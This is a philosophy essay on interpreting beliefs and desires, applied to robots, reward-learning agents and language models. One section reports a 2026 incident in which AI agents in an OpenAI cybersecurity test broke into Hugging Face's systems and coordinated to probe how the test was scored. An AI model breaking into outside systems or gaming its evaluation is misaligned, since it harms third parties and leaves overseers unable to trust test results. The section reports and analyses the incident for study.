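The natural objection is that the robot's term "the cup" is connected to the cup, since the robot uses it when it sees the cup and reaches for it. Putnam replied that this only adds sentences to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "sees" and "reaches for" as well. David Lewis answered that the term must actually have this connection to the cup, and that a sentence about the connection coming out true is not enough. Lewis seems to be right, because reinterpreting the word "cause" does not change what causes what. But his answer relies on the robot's causal relations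 to particular things, which are not part of the formal conditions.

Davidson thought this sort of indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between recording a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Two interpreters who assign different objects to the robot's terms still agree about when each of its beliefs is true, and they expect it to do the same things. This is a good reply to Putnam's argument if we only want to know how the robot takes the world to be, but it is less satisfying if we think there is a further fact about which object the robot has in mind.

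### Lewis and the problem of Karl

Lewis asked how we could work out what an ordinary man called Karl believes and wants if we knew every physical fact about him but nothing about what he thinks or means. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) reconstructs Lewis's answer from about a dozen articles.

Lewis started from folk psychology, our largely unspoken everyday understanding of one another. It includes assumptions about what typically causes beliefs, desires, experiences and intentions, and what they typically cause. Lewis held that these attitudes are whatever inner states come close enough to having those causes and effects. We also assume in folk psychology that people are fairly rational, so a system of inner states that was not fairly rational would not normally count as someone's beliefs and desires.

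Lewis used what he called principles of fit to match contents to these states. A state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if round things in front of the eyes typically cause it and it tends to produce the belief that something round is there. For beliefs and desires, Lewis offered a simplified model. Let *P* give the probability that Karl assigns to each way the world might be, and let *U* give how much he would like it to be that way. When he receives evidence *e*, his probabilities become P(· | *e*), the probabilities given *e*. *P* and *U* fit Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would then do something with the highest expected utility according to P(· | *e*) and *U*.

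Lewis thought that many different assignments would fit equally well. He therefore added principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. Fit takes priority over these principles, and they mostly break ties. They limit what Karl can want for its own sake, since "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". They also limit which hypotheses he can find plausible before he has any evidence, and they count against bizarrely complicated contents. For example, they count against interpreting Karl as wanting to live a long life if he was not born on a Monday, but an even number of weeks if he was.

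Elliott argues that critics often attack a theory Lewis did not hold. Lewis required only "near-enough rationality" of Karl, not ideal reasoning, which he thought demands far too much memory and calculation. Lewis's requirement is close to Cherniak's.

Lewis regarded beliefs as real inner states and identified them by what they typically do in creatures of the same kind. He also did not think that having a belief is just a matter of behaving in a way that the belief would explain. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of his own behaviour would not include that belief, as long as he is in a state that plays the right role in most other people. Elliott partly blames Lewis's 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation* for the confusion, because Lewis wrote it as a reply to Davidson and conceded too much common ground.

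Other critics treat evidence and behaviour as giving two separate rankings of interpretations, one based on what Karl has seen and the other on what he does. Neither ranking would take into account what Karl would have done if he had seen something else. Yet Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, partly because he would run away if he did.

Some also say that Lewis must first establish what Karl experiences and which options he is choosing between. Elliott replies that an interpreter can work out experiences, options, beliefs and desires together. One test case is an interpretation on which a woman is always certain that her only option is whatever she then does. This makes all her behaviour rational, because any action is the best of one option. Elliott rules it out because nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and had normal experiences would come to think this. This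 reason is convincing, but it depends on a substantive condition about what is reasonable to believe.

### The bubble puzzle

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops an argument that Lewis only sketched. In its example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. On the ordinary interpretation, he wants to be rich and believes hitting the seesaw will get him the money.

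On a rival interpretation, Karl believes that things behave normally inside a bubble a few hundred miles wide and that nothing exists beyond it. He wants to be rich in a world like that. He does not care whether he is rich in an ordinary world, and he is almost certain that he does not live in one.

Suppose the ordinary Karl is 98 per cent confident that the world is ordinary. He values getting the money at 10 if the world is ordinary and at 0 if there is only the bubble, so hitting the seesaw is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8 to him. The bubble-believing Karl has these probabilities and values reversed, so hitting it is worth 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 to him too. If leaving the seesaw alone is worth 0 to both, both will hit it.

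Further evidence would not help, because every ordinary world has a twin that is exactly like it inside the bubble. Karl perceives and acts only inside the bubble, so he would have the same evidence and options in either world. Williams proves that two sets of attitudes will lead to the same choices, whatever evidence arrives, as long as they give the same total probability and the same average value to each group of worlds that Karl cannot tell apart through his evidence and actions. An interpreter could even say that Karl has no attitudes about anything outside the bubble, since an agent with beliefs only about its immediate surroundings would be just as coherent as an ordinary one.

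The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl sees the stars themselves, the bubble must extend to the stars. If his immediate evidence is only an arrangement of colours and shapes, the bubble can contain little more than Karl.

The proof assumes evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good the world is likely to be given that one performs it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which first separates the possible background conditions that an action cannot affect. Under this theory, swapping pairs of worlds, as Lewis had suggested, can change which action is best. Williams shows that exchanging whole background hypotheses avoids this, so that the bubble hypothesis takes on the ordinary one's probability and all the values attached to it.

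Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't help here. If one day is hotter than another in Fahrenheit, it is also hotter in Celsius, but Karl believes in distant galaxies on one interpretation and not on the other. Williams accepts that people's beliefs may be somewhat indeterminate, but he calls this much indeterminacy "astonishingly radical".

One could object that Karl can build thoughts about distant places out of thoughts about near ones. If he can think about a hill a mile away and can double a distance in thought, he can think about places outside the bubble by doubling repeatedly. This reply is promising for agents whose thoughts have parts they can recombine. But an interpreter who relies on it needs to know how Karl's thoughts are built, not just that they make his choices rational.

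Williams later argued in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) that the correct interpretation must also make the agent substantively rational, and he defends this view in *Reply to critics*. Structural rationality includes being consistent and taking the means to one's ends, while substantive rationality means responding to reasons, by believing what the evidence supports and wanting what there is reason to want. Someone who has only met an orderly world has no good reason to think that it stops a few hundred miles away, so we should not attribute that belief to them. Similarly, when a woman picks a tomato, we should not suppose that she takes it for a lump of mud and wants to eat mud.

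The bubble puzzle strongly supports the conclusion that structural rationality is not enough to settle what an agent believes and wants. It is harder to say which reasons an interpreter may take for granted with an unfamiliar agent. Expecting unobserved places to resemble observed ones seems sensible for anything that learns from experience, but preferring tomatoes to mud is sensible only for creatures that can digest tomatoes.

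### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar problem when they try to build systems that learn what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent in three parts. Its policy is what it does in each possible state. Its reward function scores each action in each state from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants to do it there. Its planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases, false beliefs and lapses.

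An observer sees only an agent's policy and wants to know which planner and reward function produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove this in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. More observation would not help, because they assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

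Suppose that a robot has a red cup and a white cup in front of it. There are two states, ordinary light and the light of a red lamp, and two actions, taking the red cup and taking the white one. In ordinary light the robot takes the red cup. Under the lamp both cups look red, and it takes the white one. The sensible interpretation is that it wants the red cup in both states and makes a mistake under the lamp. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate interpretations that fit its behaviour equally well. In this table, each pair of numbers gives the reward for taking the red cup and then the reward for taking the white one:

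| Interpretation | Ordinary light | Red lamp | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the cup with the higher reward in ordinary light, but always takes the white cup under the lamp |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes the red cup in ordinary light and the white cup under the lamp, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the cup with the higher immediate reward |
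| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the cup with the lower immediate reward |

The greedy interpretation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy interpretation reverses both the rewards and the planner, so it predicts the same behavior.

How someone should help the robot depends on which interpretation she chooses. On the sensible interpretation, she should switch off the lamp. On the greedy one, she should leave it on, because the robot is already getting what it wants. On the anti-greedy one, she should hand it the white cup in ordinary light, and on the indifferent one, nothing she does makes any difference to it. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that even a cautious choice can go badly wrong. Whatever she does, there is some reward function on which her result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible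 shortfall.

### What the minimal conditions rule out

Cherniak's general condition excludes the anti-greedy interpretation, because an anti-greedy robot always does the worst thing it can by its own standards and so never attempts an action that suits its desires.

The indifferent interpretation, on which the robot wants nothing, also seems to fail, though less obviously. A robot without desires cannot act against them, and it breaks no rule of consistency. But it also never attempts an action that suits its desires, because it has none, and its planner would choose the same cups even if it did want something. The interpretation therefore explains no more than Dennett's story about the lectern.

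The greedy interpretation easily meets the conditions. On this interpretation, the robot always does what it most wants, and its preferences are complete and free of cycles. The robot is more rational than on the sensible interpretation, on which it makes a mistake under the lamp. An interpreter who tried to make the robot as rational as possible would therefore choose the wrong interpretation. She might object that preferring red cups in one light and white cups in another is arbitrary, but she would then need a view about which differences an agent can reasonably care about, just as Broome needed one for Maurice's holidays.

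She could also object that the greedy robot never does one thing as a means to another, since it wants each action for its own sake. Requiring some means-end reasoning would exclude this extreme version, but not a more moderate robot that wants the red cup on the table in ordinary light and the white cup on the table under the lamp. That robot opens the cupboard as a means to its end, and still never makes a mistake.

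Signs of regret do not settle what the robot wants. If it put the white cup back as soon as someone switched off the lamp, we would naturally conclude it had made a mistake. A defender of the greedy interpretation could instead add a reward for putting the cup back at that moment. We reject this because we do not expect agents to want things only in order to undo them, which is another substantive assumption.

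Reversing the sensible interpretation gives a robot that wants to avoid the red cup and whose planner is reversed. With only two states, it succeeds half the time, so it might satisfy Cherniak's condition. If the lamp were rarely on, the robot would nearly always act against its desires and would fail the condition.

### Simplicity does not help

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward function yields the policy, so no interpretation can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate interpretation needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. For the greedy one, these lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the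 highest reward. The degenerate interpretations are therefore about as simple as any interpretation can be.

This is true even if the shortest description of the robot's behaviour is that it wants the red cup and makes mistakes under the lamp. The degenerate interpretations can include that description as their account of the policy and add only a few lines, so the sensible interpretation could at best tie with them.

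Armstrong and Mindermann think a sensible account of a human being's goals would be more complex than some absurd accounts that fit the same behaviour. A sensible account has to say which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and this can't be learned from her behaviour alone. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An interpreter would have to decide how much of each price reflected the person's wants and how much the irrelevant digits. People from different cultures make such judgements differently, and one person may change her mind about them. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, because nobody has a full sensible account to measure.

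The result also depends on the programming language. One could design a language that expresses the sensible interpretation as a single symbol, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate interpretations, but not mixtures that are greedy in some states and indifferent in others.

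People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions play the same role as Lewis's principles of humanity and Williams's substantive rationality, although the three accounts start from different problems.

An interpreter might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think his confidence shows he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure she followed, we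 could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

Lewis's view that beliefs and desires are inner states has the advantage of making such evidence relevant. But the evidence helps only if we know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob. Labeling part of a program "chance of winning" doesn't by itself prove what that part represents. A theorem about probes shows that consistency alone may not identify a neural network's beliefs either.

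### What did OpenAI's agents want?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored, although a desire to steal the answers was an obvious explanation for the break-in.

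The best evidence for this is that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers well before the attack. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that they kept coordinating after that and focused on the scoring. Many were also confident that their own tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution.

This behaviour would be puzzling without a further belief. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents thought that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the agents had a reason to expect one because they had read the paper that describes the test. An agent that only wanted the answers could have stopped, whereas one that wanted a passing score and had this belief would try to learn more about the scorer.

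The agents' written reasoning is weaker evidence. The investigators had an AI model examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so counting mentions hardly separates the two motives. When the model identified each agent's main motive, about 60 per cent were most interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or records.

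The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also found that the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often took on the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on that model too. The fact that the agents already had the answers is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

Minimal rationality counts against supposing that the agents went to great lengths to get what they already had. But it does not exclude a greedy interpretation on which each agent wanted only to perform the exact actions it performed. The investigators did not discuss that possibility, and hardly anyone would expect them to. They assumed that the agents wanted something recognisable, such as a good score, and that words like "scorer" in the agents' reasoning had their usual meaning.

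Some of the agents remain hard to classify even with these assumptions. An agent that searched for other agents' records might have wanted to copy their solutions, or to see what the scorer had accepted. It would help to know whether such an agent stopped looking at the records once it had the answer to its own task.

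## Do language models meet the conditions on belief?

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that ghosts do not exist. Another user asks it to play a spirit medium, and it tells her that her late grandmother is in the room. One person who sincerely said both things would be inconsistent, but two people who each said one of them would only disagree. So to judge whether a language model's beliefs are consistent, an interpreter must first decide which of its answers belong to the same agent.

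### Model, character or conversation

The agent might be the trained model, a character that the model plays, or a single conversation. The choice determines which contradictions count against it:

| Where the two contradictory answers occur | Same model? | Same character? | Same conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one conversation, in one role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In one conversation, before and after a change of role | Yes | No | Yes |
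| In two conversations, in one role | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| In two conversations, in different roles | Yes | No | No |

The model is a natural candidate for the agent that holds beliefs, because every conversation draws on the same weights. But it would be a wildly inconsistent agent, since it will argue that ghosts exist with one user and that they don't with another. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers. The model would then often say things it did not believe, and its changing answers would be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. However, an interpreter could learn little about such a model's beliefs from its answers. Almost any reply could also be explained afterwards as an attempt to please the user.

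In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to the conversation, which he calls a thread. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the record of the conversation so far. The record links later steps to earlier ones, much as memory links a person's later thoughts to her earlier ones. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the reasoning. The weights are only numbers, and they do nothing until a computer runs them. The computer isn't a better candidate, because one machine handles many conversations at once, and a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing. It can even continue on a different model.

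On a view like Dennett's, a character in a conversation with a language model has a mind if ascribing one lets us predict the conversation efficiently and accurately. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think it plausible that characters pass this test. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that the companion a user seems to meet is an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a written record to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of one model are more like a doctor and her exact duplicate than two doctors who share a patient's notes. They admit that this does not help when a conversation switches between different models. Their main reply is that a character's mind emerges from the exchange, as the user and the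 model each try to predict the other, and was never inside a model.

Keeling and Street compare chatbots to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which one player plays a ruthless queen. Ascribing beliefs to the queen helps us predict the game, but they deny that she has a mind, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. They reject the parallel explanation of chatbots, in which the model has a mind and plays a character that has none. But that explanation has one clear advantage, which raises a difficulty for their view. When the user asks for a new role, we can predict what the model will do if we know that it takes on roles, but not if we know only the old character's beliefs.

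*The Artificial Self* treats the model, the persona and the single running instance as coherent options among many for what counts as the agent, and there may be no one right answer. But treating a single conversation as the agent has an advantage for testing consistency. Cherniak requires an agent to remove some of its inconsistencies, and to do that it must be able to bring the conflicting beliefs together. A model can look back at what it said earlier in a conversation, but not at what it said in another one, unless the company that runs the chatbot carries notes between them.

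Researchers often put each question to a model in a fresh conversation. Even if each conversation is a separate agent, so that two contradictory answers come from two agents, the contradiction counts against ascribing a settled belief to either one. Beliefs are partly dispositions to answer questions, and because the two agents start out exactly alike, each answer is evidence of what the other agent would have said to the same question.

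### Quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs. To avoid settling the matter, Chalmers introduces the term quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can make sense of its behaviour, using an appropriate method of interpretation, by ascribing to it the belief that *p*. An interpretationist would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. One can then say that a coding agent quasi-believes a file is missing without deciding whether it believes anything.

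Chalmers admits that a system can have quasi-beliefs very easily. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them about the flat's shape. Congdon complains that even ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, would quasi-desire to know more about its user, although it seems to differ from a modern chatbot in kind, not just in degree. But a demanding method of interpretation might exclude ELIZA. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that we can explain ELIZA's behaviour better by supposing that it looks up its replies in a table, because this also predicts its mistakes.

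Congdon also objects that a chatbot's quasi-beliefs are too easy to overturn. They reverse as soon as a user tells the chatbot to act as a villain, and a state that one instruction can reverse looks more like a prediction of what comes next than a state of mind. This is a good reason not to treat everything a chatbot says in a role as its belief. But the reversal is rarely complete. For example, a chatbot has to keep treating arsenic as poisonous to play a poisoner well.

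Congdon's last objection is that one could in principle switch between two models at every word and probably still get coherent replies, so there is nothing stable for a thread to consist of. But an interpreter is trying to make sense of the replies, and if they make sense together, it matters little to her how many models produced them.

Attributing "quasi-beliefs" instead of beliefs still requires consistency, because we cannot interpret a system whose behaviour fits no beliefs at all. Chalmers accepts that language models may be too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs on some subjects, but he thinks they have a large enough consistent core to have many quasi-beliefs. The tests that follow are relevant to both belief and quasi-belief.

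### Contradictions and negations

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared how language models judge such sentences and plain contradictions. They gave each of 200 claims, such as that a side gate is closed, three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". They then told 12 models that someone had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven others from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families.

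Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, the same order as people. Only Haiku, when it reasoned before answering, deviated from this order. So most of these models, like Davidson, treat an open contradiction as something nobody could sensibly assert. This is evidence of how they judge other people's statements, but a model could judge these well and still contradict itself.

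To look for less obvious conflicts, it helps to measure how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a measure based on the probabilities that a model gives to possible replies. Ask it "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure". Do the same for the ways of disagreeing. Then

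credence in *p* = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

where credence means strength of belief. Suppose that a model gives a total probability of 0.72 to agreeing that Paris is in France, 0.08 to disagreeing, and 0.2 to other replies, such as saying that it cannot discuss the matter. Its credence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. Leaving out the other replies prevents a model's reluctance to answer from looking like doubt.

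The measure covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they say it fails for a model that can lie. It is also poorly suited to models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of "yes" straight after the question may be quite different from its probability after a page of reasoning.

An agent's credences in *p* and in not-*p* should add up to one. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since the model answers the two questions separately. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) examines a similar requirement in simulations where language models act as people with opinions. When the models had the relevant evidence, Qwen's answers were exactly consistent in 215 of 288 pairs and Llama's in 210, roughly three-quarters for each. For every model, with or without evidence, the inconsistency between "true" and "false" was larger than the effect of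 rewording a question.

Inconsistencies appeared even when both alternatives were affirmative, so the trouble language models have often had with the word "not" does not fully explain them. Putting an explicit negation into the question made Qwen and Llama less consistent but Gemma more consistent. Across all 24 simulated worlds, seeing the evidence reduced the inconsistency for Qwen and Llama but increased it for Gemma.

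These results fall well short of what probability theory requires, but they easily meet Cherniak's minimal condition. Exact agreement in three-quarters of the pairs would be unlikely if a model's answer about "true" were unrelated to its answer about "false". But this consistency doesn't show knowledge, since a model that answered "50 per cent" to every question would be perfectly consistent. The models were also simulating people, so some of the inconsistency might come from the people they were simulating.

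### Attaching properties to the right things

An older result seemed to show that language models were very bad at recombining what they had learned. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn that B is A, which they called the reversal curse. A model might learn who an actor's mother was but be unable to name that woman's son. This looks like a serious failure by Evans's standard, because someone who can think that Mary is Tom's mother should also be able to think that Tom is Mary's son.

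However, the failure concerned facts that a model had to recall from its training. Even models of that period could usually reverse a statement given in the conversation. They could therefore form the reversed thought but often could not retrieve it from memory. Cherniak's Smith has much the same problem when he lights a match to look into the petrol tank.

Lederman and Mahowald describe a task that requires a model to attach properties to something under a new name. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for them, and state true facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. This is recognisably Robespierre, but a system that could only repeat sentences containing the word "Robespierre" could not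 have written it.

However, the model could have done this by recalling a biography and replacing the name throughout, which requires very little grasp of the man as distinct from the text about him. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a harder version, in which the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. The model could not learn from any earlier text which part was which. An interpreter could make this harder still by moving a part or changing its shape, then checking whether the model keeps track of it under the same name.

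Some evidence of recombination comes from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves. Every game starts with one of four moves, and the researchers excluded from the training all games that started with a particular one of the four. The model played those games just as well as the others. It had evidently learned something about squares and colours that it could apply to positions unlike any in its training. But an Othello board works much like a map, with markers in places, and by Camp's standards one can put any marker in any place without predicating anything.

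Coding agents provide better evidence that models can predicate. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents now carry out large tasks that involve correcting code in several files. To do this, an agent has to keep track of which file contains which fault. It must also be able to think of a file as faulty and later as fixed, and to think of another file as having the same fault. If it regularly attached these properties to the wrong files, its repairs would fail. Success over many steps is much harder to explain as copying than the writing of a single good paragraph about Robespierre.

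### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that language models often fail to apply concepts they have defined correctly, whereas a student who can explain a concept can usually apply it too. Seven models had to define 32 concepts and then use them by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, every model failed a high percentage of the questions about using it, in every subject area. The paper calls this percentage the potemkin rate. A model might explain, for example, that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, and then complete the third line with a word that doesn't.

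If a model says that certain lines must rhyme and then ignores the rule, stating the rule has had no effect on what it does. This is a failure of conceptual coherence, like that of the robot that labels cups perfectly but never acts on the labels.

The study does not show that the models lack the concepts, because they also got many of the questions right. It sometimes applies a stricter standard, on which a model understands a concept only if it answers ten further questions about its use correctly. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would meet that standard only about 35 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. The results do show that a model's definition of a concept is not good evidence of much else, so an interpreter should look at how the model uses the concept.

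GPT-4o, one of the models in that study, is now old, but Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap, concerning the concept of assertion, in the models they tested in 2026. Moore's sentence is absurd because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. She doesn't do this if she is only reading the words aloud. So Zheng and colleagues imagined a classroom in which each pupil reads a line from a worksheet and adds a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that".

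The models mostly detected the difference. On average, their acceptance of Robin's sentence rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 points when they did not. Their acceptance of a harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models' judgements also held up when the researchers reworded the second half of Moore's sentence, so the models had not simply memorised its wording.

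In separate questions, the researchers then asked each model what Robin could say in a given situation and what situation she could be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but believes that it is open. The models' answers to the first question implied that she would say only that the gate is not closed. But when asked what situation she could be in if she said "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is", they included this one. Such mismatches were more frequent when the models reasoned before answering. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore in their written reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time.

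Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. This seems to describe the mismatch correctly. The second answer is defensible on its own, since some philosophers think a person in Robin's position could properly say such a thing, but it does not fit with the first answer. Still, the classroom experiment shows that the models connect assertion with belief to some extent, and a minimal condition requires no more than that.

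### Ought a language model to be consistent?

A toaster does not have consistent beliefs, but it would be a mistake to call it irrational, because the norms of rationality do not apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational. They ask whether language models are also arational, or whether a model that contradicts itself is irrational, as a person would be.

On their account, whether a language model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not. A pre-trained model has learned only to predict text, so the function of its internal states is to predict text well. Even if it represents the world, a false but simple representation would serve that function if it led to good predictions, so these states are not beliefs.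 The text it learns from is also full of contradictions, and a model that removed them would predict that text less well.

Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's states also acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think they can then be beliefs. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might have the same effect, and so might training on text selected for its truth. A model that aims at truth ought to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

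The same goes for credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. We can measure its inaccuracy by counting true as 1 and false as 0, squaring each credence's distance from the truth, and adding the squares. The total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.5, the total would be only 0.5 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever happens.

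Hofweber and colleagues explain persuasively why consistency matters, but their account of belief has an odd result. They say that training on true text is enough for belief only if somebody chose the text because it was true. If two identical models were trained on the same true text, one because somebody chose it for its truth and the other by luck, only the first would have beliefs, even though both would answer every question the same way. They also admit that raters reward what they think is true, which is not always true.

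If Hofweber and colleagues are right, inconsistent answers from a model that aims at truth may show that it is irrational, but not that it has no beliefs. Even irrationality is hard to prove, because the model may only be reproducing contradictions in its training text. In related work, the same researchers trained a model from scratch on text whose consistency they controlled, and its probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was. They take this largely as a sign that the norms have an effect, but it could equally be copying, since a model that only predicts text would do the same. A model more consistent than its training text would be clearer evidence of that effect.

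### How much inconsistency is too much?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that an interpretationist should take seriously the view that language models have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs explains behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations and are easy to work out. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. We could in principle predict this from the model's weights, but it is far easier to predict it by supposing that the model believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about professors.

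Ascribing beliefs to a model helps us predict its answers even when it makes things up. If it says without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, ascribing beliefs about Lu would no longer help. If its answers on every topic were that inconsistent, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs. Occasional failures would not justify that conclusion, because people also do things that their beliefs do not explain, such as shivering and making slips of the tongue.

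The evidence fits the milder case. The models' inconsistencies are common, and some are strange, but a great many of their answers are consistent with one another. The studies of models' preferences show a similar pattern.

Lederman and Mahowald's second argument concerns names that a language model invents, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. A photocopied name refers to someone because a person wrote the original. A model's words could refer in the same way if the model only passed on what people had written, as photocopiers and libraries do. But nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before, so the name's reference could not come from earlier use. The usual explanation is that a new name refers to someone because its user intends it to, and a model with intentions could make a name refer in this way.

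Perhaps the reference comes from the user who asked for the name. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same request. They find it more tempting to deny that the new names refer at all, and they count the argument as only some evidence for ascribing intentions to models. That seems fair, because anyone who already doubts that a model has intentions can also doubt that its invented names refer to anyone, and say that readers just work out whom the description fits.

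Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world than that they act on beliefs and desires. They see coding agents as striking evidence, but they mention several complications. An agent's goals come from its user, it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. The first two seem minor, since employees also take their goals from other people and someone without lasting memories can still have beliefs. The dependence on wording is more serious, because a state that guides action only when a request is worded a certain way is hardly a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that each session might be a separate agent with its own fairly stable beliefs. This explains why sessions differ, but not why an agent would change its mind within a session because someone reworded a question.

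DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks interpretationism attributes far too much to machines. An interpretationist would have to say that the chess computer Deep Blue knew how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. These interpretations may be coherent, but in DeVita's view they don't describe what is happening inside the machine. Words like "believe" suggest that it has states like those of a living creature with a brain. The term "quasi-belief" avoids that suggestion but tells us little, because it describes only how a system behaves and may miss internal states of a kind that no animal has.

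This objection counts against anyone who infers feelings or consciousness from talk of belief, but it is weaker against interpretationists, who never claimed that belief requires a brain. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an alien with entirely different insides could plausibly have beliefs. An interpreter can also attribute more to some machines than to others. A vacuum cleaner that can use its map only to clean has very few concepts and can combine hardly any of them, whereas a language model can use what it knows about a flat to describe it, price it or plan a party there.

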